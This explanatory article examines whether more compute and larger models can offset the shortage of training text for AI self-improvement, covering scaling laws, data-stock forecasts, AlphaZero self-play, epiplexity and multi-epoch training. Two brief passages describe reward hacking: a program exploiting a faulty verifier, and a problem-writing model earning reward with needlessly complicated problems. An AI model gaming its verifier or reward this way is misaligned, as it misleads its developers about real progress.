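# Can more compute and larger models overcome the data limits on AI self-improvement?

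## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Self-improvement, in artificial intelligence, is a process in which an AI system's own outputs or work make that system, or its successor, more capable. Such a system needs something to learn from, and the usual source, text written by people, is running short relative to demand. Developers build large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, by running enormous amounts of calculation over this text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of text on the web at about 3% a year. Compute, the amount of calculation, grows about fourfold a year in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Over five years, those rates give 16% more text and roughly a thousand times more compute.

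Whether larger models and more compute can make up for the missing data depends partly on what kind of self-improvement one has in mind.

### Three processes under one name

In the simplest process, a model trains on its own outputs. It writes answers, explanations or whole documents, a filter discards the poor ones, and training continues on the rest. The model first learns to write from human text. After that it can generate practically unlimited text, but this text may contain little that the model has yet to learn. Improvement then depends largely on whether the filter adds information that the model lacked.

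A model can also learn by self-play, creating its own opponents or problems, or from a verifier, which is anything that judges answers, such as a program, the rules of a game, a person or another model. A chess program that learns this way needs the rules but no human games. A language model that practises mathematics needs problems, a way to check its answers, and enough initial skill to get some right. Both can run out of problems worth solving and reliable ways to judge the solutions, and more web text would do little to fix that.

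Self-improvement also covers AI systems that do the research behind their successors by writing training code, designing experiments and interpreting the results. If each improved system improves the next one, the process is recursive. Gains need not come from more data, since a better training method gets more out of the same text. But research has its own data needs, because it depends on experimental results, which take time and compute to produce, and on skills that experienced researchers have often never written down.

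The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. The loop must run without continuous human supervision, though it may use verifiers or teacher models, and each round must build on the outputs of earlier rounds. A single round of training on model-written text would not qualify. The survey finds that most existing research examines one stage of the loop at a time. Claims about a whole self-improving system therefore usually rest on evidence about its parts.

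### Size, data and the scaling law

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. 100 tokens make about 80 English words. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. A model's size is its number of parameters.

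Loss measures a model's error on text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A loss of 2 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 13.5%. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a training run takes about six FLOP per parameter per token.

In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the results to relate loss to size and data. Their formula is a scaling law, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model they built to test their findings:

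L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and unlimited data, because no amount of training would let a model always predict which of several suitable words a writer chose. A/N^α, the size term, is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β, the data term, is the extra loss from having finite data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

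The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded its constants too coarsely. Their corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

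The table applies it to a model with 70 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, and to some larger runs.

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1 trillion | 0.082 | 0.085 | 1.984 |
| 700 billion | 1 trillion | 0.037 | 0.085 | 1.939 |
| 7 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.016 | 0.085 | 1.919 |
| unlimited | 1 trillion | 0 | 0.085 | 1.902 |
| 70 billion | 10 trillion | 0.082 | 0.037 | 1.935 |
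| 700 billion | 10 trillion | 0.037 | 0.037 | 1.890 |

Increasing the parameters tenfold lowers the loss by about 0.045. The next tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.020, and no increase in model size reduces the 0.085 that comes from having just a trillion tokens. These differences look tiny because most of the loss cannot be removed. In the first row, training can still reduce the loss by up to 0.167, and slightly more than half of that is the data term.

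The hope that size can replace data goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that larger models were more sample-efficient, meaning that they reached a given loss after fewer tokens. A model eight times larger needed only about five times as much data to avoid a penalty.

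The corrected Chinchilla formula contains the same effect. To reach the loss in the table's first row, a model of 700 billion parameters needs about 310 billion tokens instead of a trillion, but uses about three times as much compute. That tradeoff is worthwhile for anyone with spare computers and no more text. However, even a model of unlimited size would need about 160 billion tokens to reach that loss.

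Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to use extra compute mostly to make models larger, with less than twice the data for ten times the compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, separates this advice from the finding about sample efficiency. Hoffmann and colleagues overturned the advice, finding that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so that ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many of each. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on a wide range of tests, using the same compute and four times the data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the method under various perturbations and confirmed Hoffmann's guidance. These results are consistent with the observation that a larger model gets more from each token, but they mean that,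 while fresh text is available, training on more of it is a better use of compute than Kaplan's team thought.

Once fresh text is no longer available, developers can still enlarge the model and leave the dataset as it is. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, calculated how much this would help with a stock of 300 trillion tokens. The gains level off at the equivalent of about a further hundredfold increase in compute under balanced scaling, in which model size and data grow together. The corrected constants give a similar result at a smaller scale. A model of unlimited size trained on a trillion tokens would match one with about 400 billion parameters trained on 7.4 trillion tokens. Size could therefore substitute for at most a roughly sevenfold increase in data, and the compute required would rise without limit as the model approached that ceiling.

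These figures may be unreliable, especially where data is scarcest. The example is outside the range of the original runs in both model size and data. Besiroglu and colleagues also left five runs out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. Those runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, under 0.4, and some had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute. The 7-trillion-parameter model in the table would have only 0.14 tokens per parameter, so its predicted loss may well be too low.

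The shape of the formula is also in doubt. Hoffmann and colleagues add separate terms for model size and data, which implies that a larger model brings the same benefit whether data is scarce or plentiful. Kaplan and colleagues had put size and data inside a single bracket, so that a shortage of one reduces the benefit of increasing the other. *Skaling* (2026) returns to a coupled formula, which in most of the paper's comparisons predicts runs outside the fitted range more accurately than the additive one. On one large set of runs, its error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the additive formula's. In Kaplan's formula, as in Hoffmann's, enlarging the model eventually stops helping, and the loss levels off at a value that depends only on the amount of data.

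Each of these laws describes a particular way of training, usually a single pass over fresh text. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which follows different laws, or change the training method.

### How much text is left

Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at the research institute Epoch AI, made the best-known estimate of the stock of public text. Their paper, first posted in 2022 and revised in 2024, starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. A page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they reach a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

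The team adjusted this raw count for quality and repetition. They judged that developers could train on only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without a significant loss of performance. Training on that text repeatedly raises the effective stock by a factor of up to five, to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. The team then compared this stock with the size of training datasets, which had historically grown about 2.4 times a year and reached 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024. In the median projection, datasets would match the stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

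That forecast calls for caution because its date has already changed. In the 2022 version, high-quality text ran out by 2024. The revised version has a later date because other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than curated collections of books and papers, and that models could benefit from training on the same text several times, although neither finding added any text to the web. However, many developers train smaller models on more text than the balanced recipe requires, because small models are cheaper to run. Moderate overtraining moved the forecast date forward to 2027, and extreme overtraining moved it to 2025.

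By late 2026, the period in which data was forecast to run out has begun, and belief in a shortage has grown faster than the measured evidence for one. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that in November a panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence concluded that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data. The panel's members expect further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models, and letting models reason for longer before they answer. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 also discusses "peak data" and, according to The Living Library, cites projections that data will run out between 2026 and 2032. The 2024 forecast gave the same dates, so the passage is only weak evidence that anyone has made a new estimate.

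Elon Musk has gone further, claiming that AI has exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes this and points out that almost all of today's models grew out of the public web. Developers often keep the size of their datasets secret, so outsiders have trouble settling the matter, and the 2028 median has been neither confirmed nor refuted. Villalobos and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their analysis because of this secrecy.

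The shortage is also uneven. A developer who needs text in one language or on one specialised subject can run short well before the global supply runs out. Chinese, for example, accounts for just 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026) in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and Beijing has a plan to build national datasets that runs to 2028.

Adding more human text does not delay the shortage for long when demand more than doubles every year. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social platforms and messaging apps hold enough words to raise the total to some 3,000 trillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the bottleneck by about a year and a half and gravely harm privacy. Paying people to write would be even worse value. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars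 in wages. Models write far more cheaply, and OpenAI's alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, so there would be no shortage if any words were good enough for training.

### What makes data good

Villalobos and colleagues define one dataset as higher quality than another of similar size if training on it gives a better model. They cite an experiment in which training on the best tenth of a web crawl worked as well as training on all of it, and the other nine tenths seemed to add nothing that repeating the best tenth would not. For AI self-improvement, this definition amounts to three requirements.

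The data has to be correct, since a model that trains on faulty proofs learns to write faulty proofs. It has to be new to the model, because a sentence the model already predicts well hardly changes its parameters. It also has to be at the edge of the model's ability. Suppose a model tries a problem sixteen times and training rewards the attempts that succeed. If all sixteen fail, there is nothing to reward, and if all sixteen succeed, the rewards don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Three successes are much more useful, because they show something the model can do but not yet reliably.

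Two of these requirements depend on the learner. A set of school algebra problems can be excellent material for a weak model but worthless for a strong one, even though every answer is correct. Good data therefore loses its value as a model improves. Yang and colleagues see the same difficulty in human feedback, which may stop being informative once a model is as capable as the people who give it. Tasks at the edge of a strong model's ability tend to need experts to write them, and the supply of experts is limited.

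### The hopeful and the doubtful answer

*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, sets out both sides. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, is hopeful. He argues that much more efficient learning must be possible, because people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI systems consume. AI systems that have automated their own research could, in his view, quickly find out how to do it. They would practise on synthetic data and in simulated environments, and would need only a little human data to confirm that the method works outside those settings. Epoch AI is also fairly optimistic, for more conventional reasons. In *AI in 2030*, it expects the largest models of 2030 to use a thousand times the compute of those of 2025, and judges that synthetic data and data from other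 media, such as images and video, should be enough to train them.

The comparison with human learning is weaker than it looks. The article notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but that teenager has already spent more than a decade seeing, moving and judging distances. The example shows that efficient learning is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon people or AI systems will discover how to achieve it.

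Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that more compute and larger models can overcome the data limits. Better algorithms cannot extract what no dataset contains, and he thinks this rules out much of what AI research requires, including the judgement of experienced people, knowledge of how to run huge computing clusters, and the results of studies that nobody has done yet. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likewise expects models to need vast numbers of recorded examples of experts at work in every field in which they are to be competent. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, it would take months to gather enough recordings to begin, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail.

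## Go and chess programs that learned only from their own games

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known program to surpass human ability without human examples. It plays Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones. DeepMind's first versions of AlphaGo began their training with expert moves from human games, and one of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* in October 2017. It started from random play and was given only the rules.

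### How the programs learn

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for every possible move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. Its parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

Before each move the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that have scored well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update the average score of every move along the way. After the last simulation, the program counts how often the search chose each move and turns the counts into a second set of probabilities, π. These usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own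 probabilities do, because the search looks several moves ahead.

The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities get closer to those of the search, and the third penalizes large parameters. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which find better moves that become the next training targets.

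The loop works as long as the network plays better with search than without it, and at the end of training the difference was still large. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move and 5,185 when it used search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100 games to 0 at the end of the run. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had the same algorithm and architecture but also used human games and handcrafted features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

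The 100–0 result overstates the benefit of self-play, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When the team trained old and new designs on the same set of games, the new type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. For a fairer comparison, the team trained the new design once through self-play and once on expert moves from human games. The human-trained network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human professionals' moves, but the self-play program beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

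*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) applied AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaGo Zero had trained on rotated and reflected copies of each position, but AlphaZero did not, because chess and shogi lack the symmetry of Go. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the shogi champion Elmo after less than two. In matches of 100 games, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

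*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program can be both general and strong. The method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the results are not evidence that skill at chess helps with Go.

AlphaZero's developers used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 chips of a newer type to train the networks on those games. Most of the computing power therefore went into making data, which is harder for a developer with a fixed stock of text.

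### What more compute buys

DeepMind's papers report a few very large runs, which show little about how strength depends on compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied this with about 200 small AlphaZero models that played Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The game suits this study because the board can be any size and a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so the maximum possible strength is known. Jones varied the board from 3×3 to 9×9 and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Training all the models took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards.

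Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the time. Each step up in board size required about seven times as much compute for perfect play. Jones could predict the results on large boards from those on small ones, and saw no sudden jumps that might have indicated a key insight.

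Jones also measured how much search a program could replace with training. With ten times the training compute, a program could play equally well with about 15 times less search. At that rate, a player that needs a search tree of 225 positions could manage with a single position after a hundred times more training. More training couldn't reduce the search any further, since one position is the minimum. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute through search than through training. He suggests that training takes more compute than one might hope because it has to improve play in every position, whereas a search only has to improve one move.

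Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, separated the effect of compute from that of network size. They trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four, where the goal is to line up four discs dropped into a grid, and on Pentago, where the goal is to line up five marbles on a board whose quarters rotate. The networks had hidden layers of 4 to 256 neurons, and they repeated every run with six random seeds. They then calculated ratings from matches among 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players.

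Their measure of playing strength, γ, is related to the Elo rating r by r = 400 log₁₀ γ. When players i and j meet, player i's expected score is γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ), counting a draw as half a win. A constant gain in Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, C, therefore means that strength follows a power law, γ ∝ C^α. The same holds for the number of parameters. The table gives the exponents. Neumann and Gros calculated the one for Hex from Jones's results.

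| Game | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for compute | Expected score with ten times the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.88 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Pentago | 0.87 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Hex | no estimate | about 1.3 | 95% |

The parameter exponents apply when the network is trained until it stops improving, and the compute exponents apply when the network is the best size for its compute budget. Dividing the compute exponent by the parameter exponent shows how the best size grows with compute, C. It is proportional to about C^0.62 in Connect Four and C^0.63 in Pentago. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about four times as large, compared with 3.2 times under Hoffmann's rule for language models. Larger networks also played better than smaller ones after training on the same number of positions, which matches the sample efficiency Kaplan and colleagues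 found in larger language models.

These laws have no counterpart to the Chinchilla data term, which does not shrink as the model grows. In self-play, more compute also produces more games to learn from, and the trends continued until the programs were close to perfect play and had almost nothing left to learn.

How far this carries over to larger games is uncertain. The networks were tiny, and Neumann and Gros could not explain why the exponent for Hex is more than twice the one they found. If their rule for the best network size holds for Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to a hundred times too small for their training budgets. That would fit the long, nearly flat ends of their training curves. But those programs used a different type of network on much more complicated games, and nobody had measured their scaling in the same way.

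### Can a system gain information from its own outputs?

An old result in information theory seems to rule out this kind of learning. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, set out the objection before answering it. Let W be something one wants to know, X some data about it, and Y anything produced from X alone, with or without added randomness. The data processing inequality states that

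I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I(X; W) is the mutual information, the average number of bits of information that X provides about W. Processing the data can never increase this information.

Suppose a bag contains either 75% red balls and 25% blue ones, or the reverse, with both equally likely. Finding out which takes one bit of information. Drawing one red ball raises the chance that the bag is mostly red to 75%, which provides about 0.19 bits. A program that learns from this draw could write a thousand reports of red balls, but a reader who knows where they came from should still be only 75% sure that the bag is mostly red. A thousand real draws, with the ball put back each time, would practically settle the question.

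The inequality implies that the output of a model trained on human-written text contains no more information about the world than the text does. It doesn't apply if something else that depends on the state of the world also helps to produce the output. For example, a laboratory test that rejects false hypotheses adds information that was not in the text.

AlphaZero had no laboratory, and the rules of its games never changed. The objection to it is slightly different and uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A short program containing the rules of chess, the learning algorithm and a starting number for its random choices would eventually output the trained network, so by this measure the network contains hardly more information than the program. Yet the network takes up megabytes and plays chess better than any human.

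Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to an assumption that whoever receives the information can compute without limit. Such an observer could work out the best move in every chess position from the rules alone, so self-play would add nothing. Similarly, being told that the prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97 supplies no new information in the classical sense, because the number fully determines its factors. But someone who would otherwise have to find them by trial and error does learn something from the answer. Self-play can help a real learner in the same way, because it has limited time and has not worked out everything the rules imply.

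Their formal version takes a dataset X and a time limit T. It considers every program P that can both generate such data and calculate its probability within the limit, and selects the one, P*, that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first part is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this much time can extract. The second part for P* is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that still looks random to that learner. A string that repeats 01 has little epiplexity or entropy. A string of coin flips also has almost no epiplexity, since no program describes it better than a list of the flips, but its entropy is high.

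Cellular automata show how calculation can create structure. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either on or off, that change step by step according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the models learned almost at once. Under rule 30 they made no progress, because they could not distinguish the result from random data. Under rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are about equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run, so data generated by calculation does not necessarily contain anything to learn.

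In another experiment with rule 54, the models could work through the intermediate rows before giving the last one. Above a certain amount of compute, this method worked better and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the models had learned the simple rule itself. With enough compute, the complicated patterns were no longer worth learning, which supports the claim that they counted as information only for a learner that could not do the full calculation.

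Finzi and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that a simple calculation can greatly increase the apparent randomness of data. They prove only that some datasets have epiplexity, their measure of structure, that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the dataset's size, which grows very slowly. The larger amounts they report for text, chess games and automata are estimates from training neural networks. High epiplexity also doesn't show that what a model learned will be useful for any particular task.

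The theory also implies that, where the loss follows a Chinchilla-type law, the epiplexity of a fixed dataset of D tokens approaches a ceiling proportional to D^(1−β) as compute grows. With the corrected value of β, about 0.37, ten times as much data raises the ceiling by a factor of about 4.3, while more compute on the same data cannot raise it. Self-play avoids this ceiling by using compute to generate more data.

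None of this helps with facts that do not follow from the available data. However long a learner thinks about one red ball, it cannot work out the colour of the next. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the theory to markets, distinguishes uncertainty that a learner could remove by discovering how something works from uncertainty due to real randomness. Only the first kind is useful for learning. Many other facts are neither random nor deducible from existing text, such as whether a new drug damages the liver or how a particular factory solved a production problem. A perfect simulation of physics might supply some of them, but Finzi and colleagues think it would probably require more compute than any physical observer could have. Tom Reed's objection about studies that nobody has done therefore still holds.

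### What made games suitable

Board games have exact rules, which contain everything that bears on good play. A program that knows them is missing no facts, only calculation.

The same rules allow games to be simulated with nothing but compute. AlphaGo Zero could play 29 million games without a board or an opponent, and could look ahead because the rules determine exactly which position follows each move. A robot that learns by handling real objects has to wait for each attempt to finish, and Neumann and Gros name robotics as a field where the sample efficiency of larger networks could therefore be valuable.

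Games also have a perfect verifier, because the final position determines who won regardless of how the program played. This matters more as training continues, because a program that trains against a faulty verifier can learn to exploit its faults. Song, Seo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* that language tasks often lack both a well-defined environment and a reliable automatic check.

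Finally, self-play provides an opponent that always matches the learner. A program that started with random moves against Lee Sedol would lose every game and learn almost nothing from the results. Against itself it wins about half the time, and its games get harder as it improves, without anyone having to set the difficulty. A language model that practises mathematics has no such opponent, so it needs a steady supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. When a second model writes them, progress tends to level off. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the second model learning to earn its reward with needlessly complicated problems.

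## Training repeatedly on a fixed stock of text

Self-play uses extra compute to generate new games to learn from. A developer with a fixed stock of text can't do this, but can use the compute to train on the same text again. One full pass through the training data is called an epoch. Until 2023, most developers of large language models trained for only one epoch, and some researchers advised against any repetition.

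### The four-epoch rule

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, reported more than 400 training runs, with models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 epochs. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size for one epoch on 178 billion, using the same compute for each. The first model's final loss was only 0.5% higher. Smaller models, with 4.2 billion parameters, also did about equally well on 19 language tasks when three quarters of their training consisted of repeats. The four-epoch rule comes from this paper and holds that four passes over a text are nearly as good as one pass over four times as much.

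To describe what happens after more epochs, the team replaced the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla law with a smaller, effective number:

D_eff = D · [1 + R*(1 − e^(−r/R*))]

D is the number of fresh tokens, r is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. While r is small compared with R*, each extra pass adds almost D tokens. After that, the value of each further pass decays exponentially, and the total never exceeds (1 + R*) · D. The fit gave an R* of about 15. With 100 billion tokens, four epochs are worth 372 billion fresh tokens, 16 epochs about 1,050 billion, and no number of epochs more than 1,600 billion. The team discounted surplus parameters in the same way, so a model far too large for its text counts as a smaller one.

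More compute can greatly improve a model trained on a very small stock of text, up to a point. With 100 million tokens, roughly what remains after filtering the available text in languages such as Basque or Slovenian, the best model for a single epoch has about 7 million parameters. Training larger models for many epochs more than halved the loss, although the best result took some 7,000 times as much compute. Beyond that, more compute made the loss rise again. The formula cannot reproduce this rise, which Muennighoff's team left out because they expected suitable regularisation, meaning measures that discourage a model from memorising its training text, to prevent it.

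### A ceiling that depends on the model and the corpus

The formula also assumes that R* is the same for every model and every dataset. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested this assumption with models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. They used 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens and up to 120 billion derived tokens, which they obtained by repeating or paraphrasing the fresh ones. Their compute-data law is

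L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D′ is the number of derived tokens. The effectiveness function η gives the average value of a derived token, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (as good as a fresh token). Without derived tokens, the formula is the ordinary Chinchilla law.

The team measured η by working out, for each run with derived tokens, which value would account for the observed loss. As they added derived tokens, η fell and the total contribution ηD′ levelled off. They described this with the same exponential curve that Muennighoff's team had used:

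η = (R*/r) · (1 − e^(−r/R*))

Here r is D′/D, which for repetition is again the number of extra passes. R* is therefore a ceiling on what derived tokens can contribute, measured in multiples of the original corpus. The new element is that the ceiling varies:

R* = K · (D/N)^ρ · N^σ

For repetition, the fitted values are ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. A version with a constant ceiling had a prediction error about 40% higher. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that Hoffmann's rule recommends, the calculation is

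ln R* = 10.93 − 0.42 · ln 20 − 0.41 · ln(600,000,000) = 1.38

which makes R* about 4.0. However long training continues, repetition can add no more than the equivalent of four further corpora. The table repeats the calculation for larger models, always at 20 fresh tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Fresh tokens | Repetition ceiling R* | Largest possible drop in loss from repetition | Paraphrasing ceiling R* |
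|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.0 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 7 billion (extrapolation) | 140 billion | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 70 billion (extrapolation) | 1.4 trillion | 0.6 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

The last two rows are far outside the fitted range, since 70 billion parameters is more than a hundred times the size of the largest model in the study.

The law divides training into three regimes according to which resource limits the model. With the fitted constants, the 600-million-parameter model reaches a loss of 2.71 after one epoch. Unlimited repetition would lower this to 2.36, and unlimited fresh text to 2.02. Between 2.71 and 2.36 the model is compute-bound, because further passes still help. Between 2.36 and 2.02 it is data-bound, and only fresh text helps. At 2.02 it is model-bound, and further progress requires more parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter model the corresponding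 losses are about 1.61, 1.60 and 1.52, so fresh text would have to provide more than four fifths of what the model could still gain from data.

Under this fit, larger models gain less from repetition partly because their ceiling is lower. At a constant number of tokens per parameter, the ceiling falls by a factor of about 2.6 for every tenfold increase in model size. A larger model at that ratio is also trained on more text, so repetition has a smaller data term to reduce.

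These comparisons, however, enlarge the corpus together with the model. Rearranging the formula gives a ceiling proportional to D^−0.42 · N^0.01. On this fit, having more text to repeat lowers the ceiling, but a model ten times larger trained on the same corpus has practically the same ceiling. Model size could still have a separate effect because the exponents are uncertain, with 95% intervals from −0.71 to −0.15 for ρ and from −0.55 to −0.35 for σ.

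The large-model figures are rough for other reasons too. The law's typical error on repeated runs is about 3.5% of the loss, while the total benefit it predicts for the 70-billion-parameter model is about 1%. When Qin and colleagues removed the 15 worst-fitting of their 356 runs, σ changed from −0.63 to about −0.41. They conclude that the four-epoch rule applies only to models of around 3 billion parameters near 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should train for fewer epochs. But their criterion is the number of epochs needed to reach 90% of the ceiling, and the published constants put that number closer to six at 3 billion parameters.

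### Paraphrasing instead of repeating

Qin and colleagues compared training on exact repeats with training on paraphrases, which might stay useful for longer because they present the same content in new words. They had SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, rewrite each document up to 16 times as questions, mathematics problems, lists of frequently asked questions or tables. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on the paraphrases clearly beat repetition for models below about 50 million parameters, but repetition clearly won above about 190 million.

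The paraphrasing ceiling falls by a factor of 20 for each tenfold increase in model size at that ratio. Extrapolating the fit suggests that paraphrases would barely help a model with 7 billion parameters. The result comes from only one small paraphraser and four styles of rewriting, so better rewriting might still help large models.

The study did not count the compute used to generate the paraphrases, on the grounds that a developer can do this separately from training. Generating a token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, compared with six for training on one. Generating a token with SmolLM2 therefore takes about as much compute as training the 600-million-parameter model on it, and about 40 times as much as training the 14-million-parameter model on it. The omission matters most for the small models, where paraphrasing looked best, unless the developer reuses the paraphrases in many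 training runs.

### When another epoch does harm

In the formulas above, an extra pass can be useless but can never raise the loss. Real models do get worse if they train on the same text for too long, because they overfit: they learn peculiarities of that text that do not carry over to anything else. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add this cost as a separate term:

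L = E + A/N^α + B/[D(1 + r)]^β + P · r · N/D

Repeated tokens now count in full in the data term, but every extra pass adds a penalty proportional to N/D, the number of parameters per fresh token. Doubling the model's size therefore doubles the penalty for repeating the same text. The constant P was 0.023 in runs with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion fresh tokens and up to 16 epochs.

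This simple version accounted for 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the exponential formula. On the runs that Muennighoff's team had published, the figures were 94% and 84%. A version with four constants, in which the penalty grows faster than the number of passes, reached 99% on the new runs.

The two approaches imply different ways to spend extra compute. Muennighoff's team recommended increasing epochs somewhat faster than parameters. Under the penalty law, beyond some amount of compute, a developer should use a larger model and fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model that was optimal under each law for a stock of 500 million tokens, first with 10^19 FLOP and then with twice as much. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

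| Law behind the choice | Model and epochs at 10^19 FLOP | Perplexity | Model and epochs at 2 × 10^19 FLOP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh | 390 million, 8 epochs | 18.95 | 700 million, 10 epochs | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million, 6 epochs | 18.65 | 950 million, 7 epochs | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million, 5 epochs | 18.48 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs | 17.73 |

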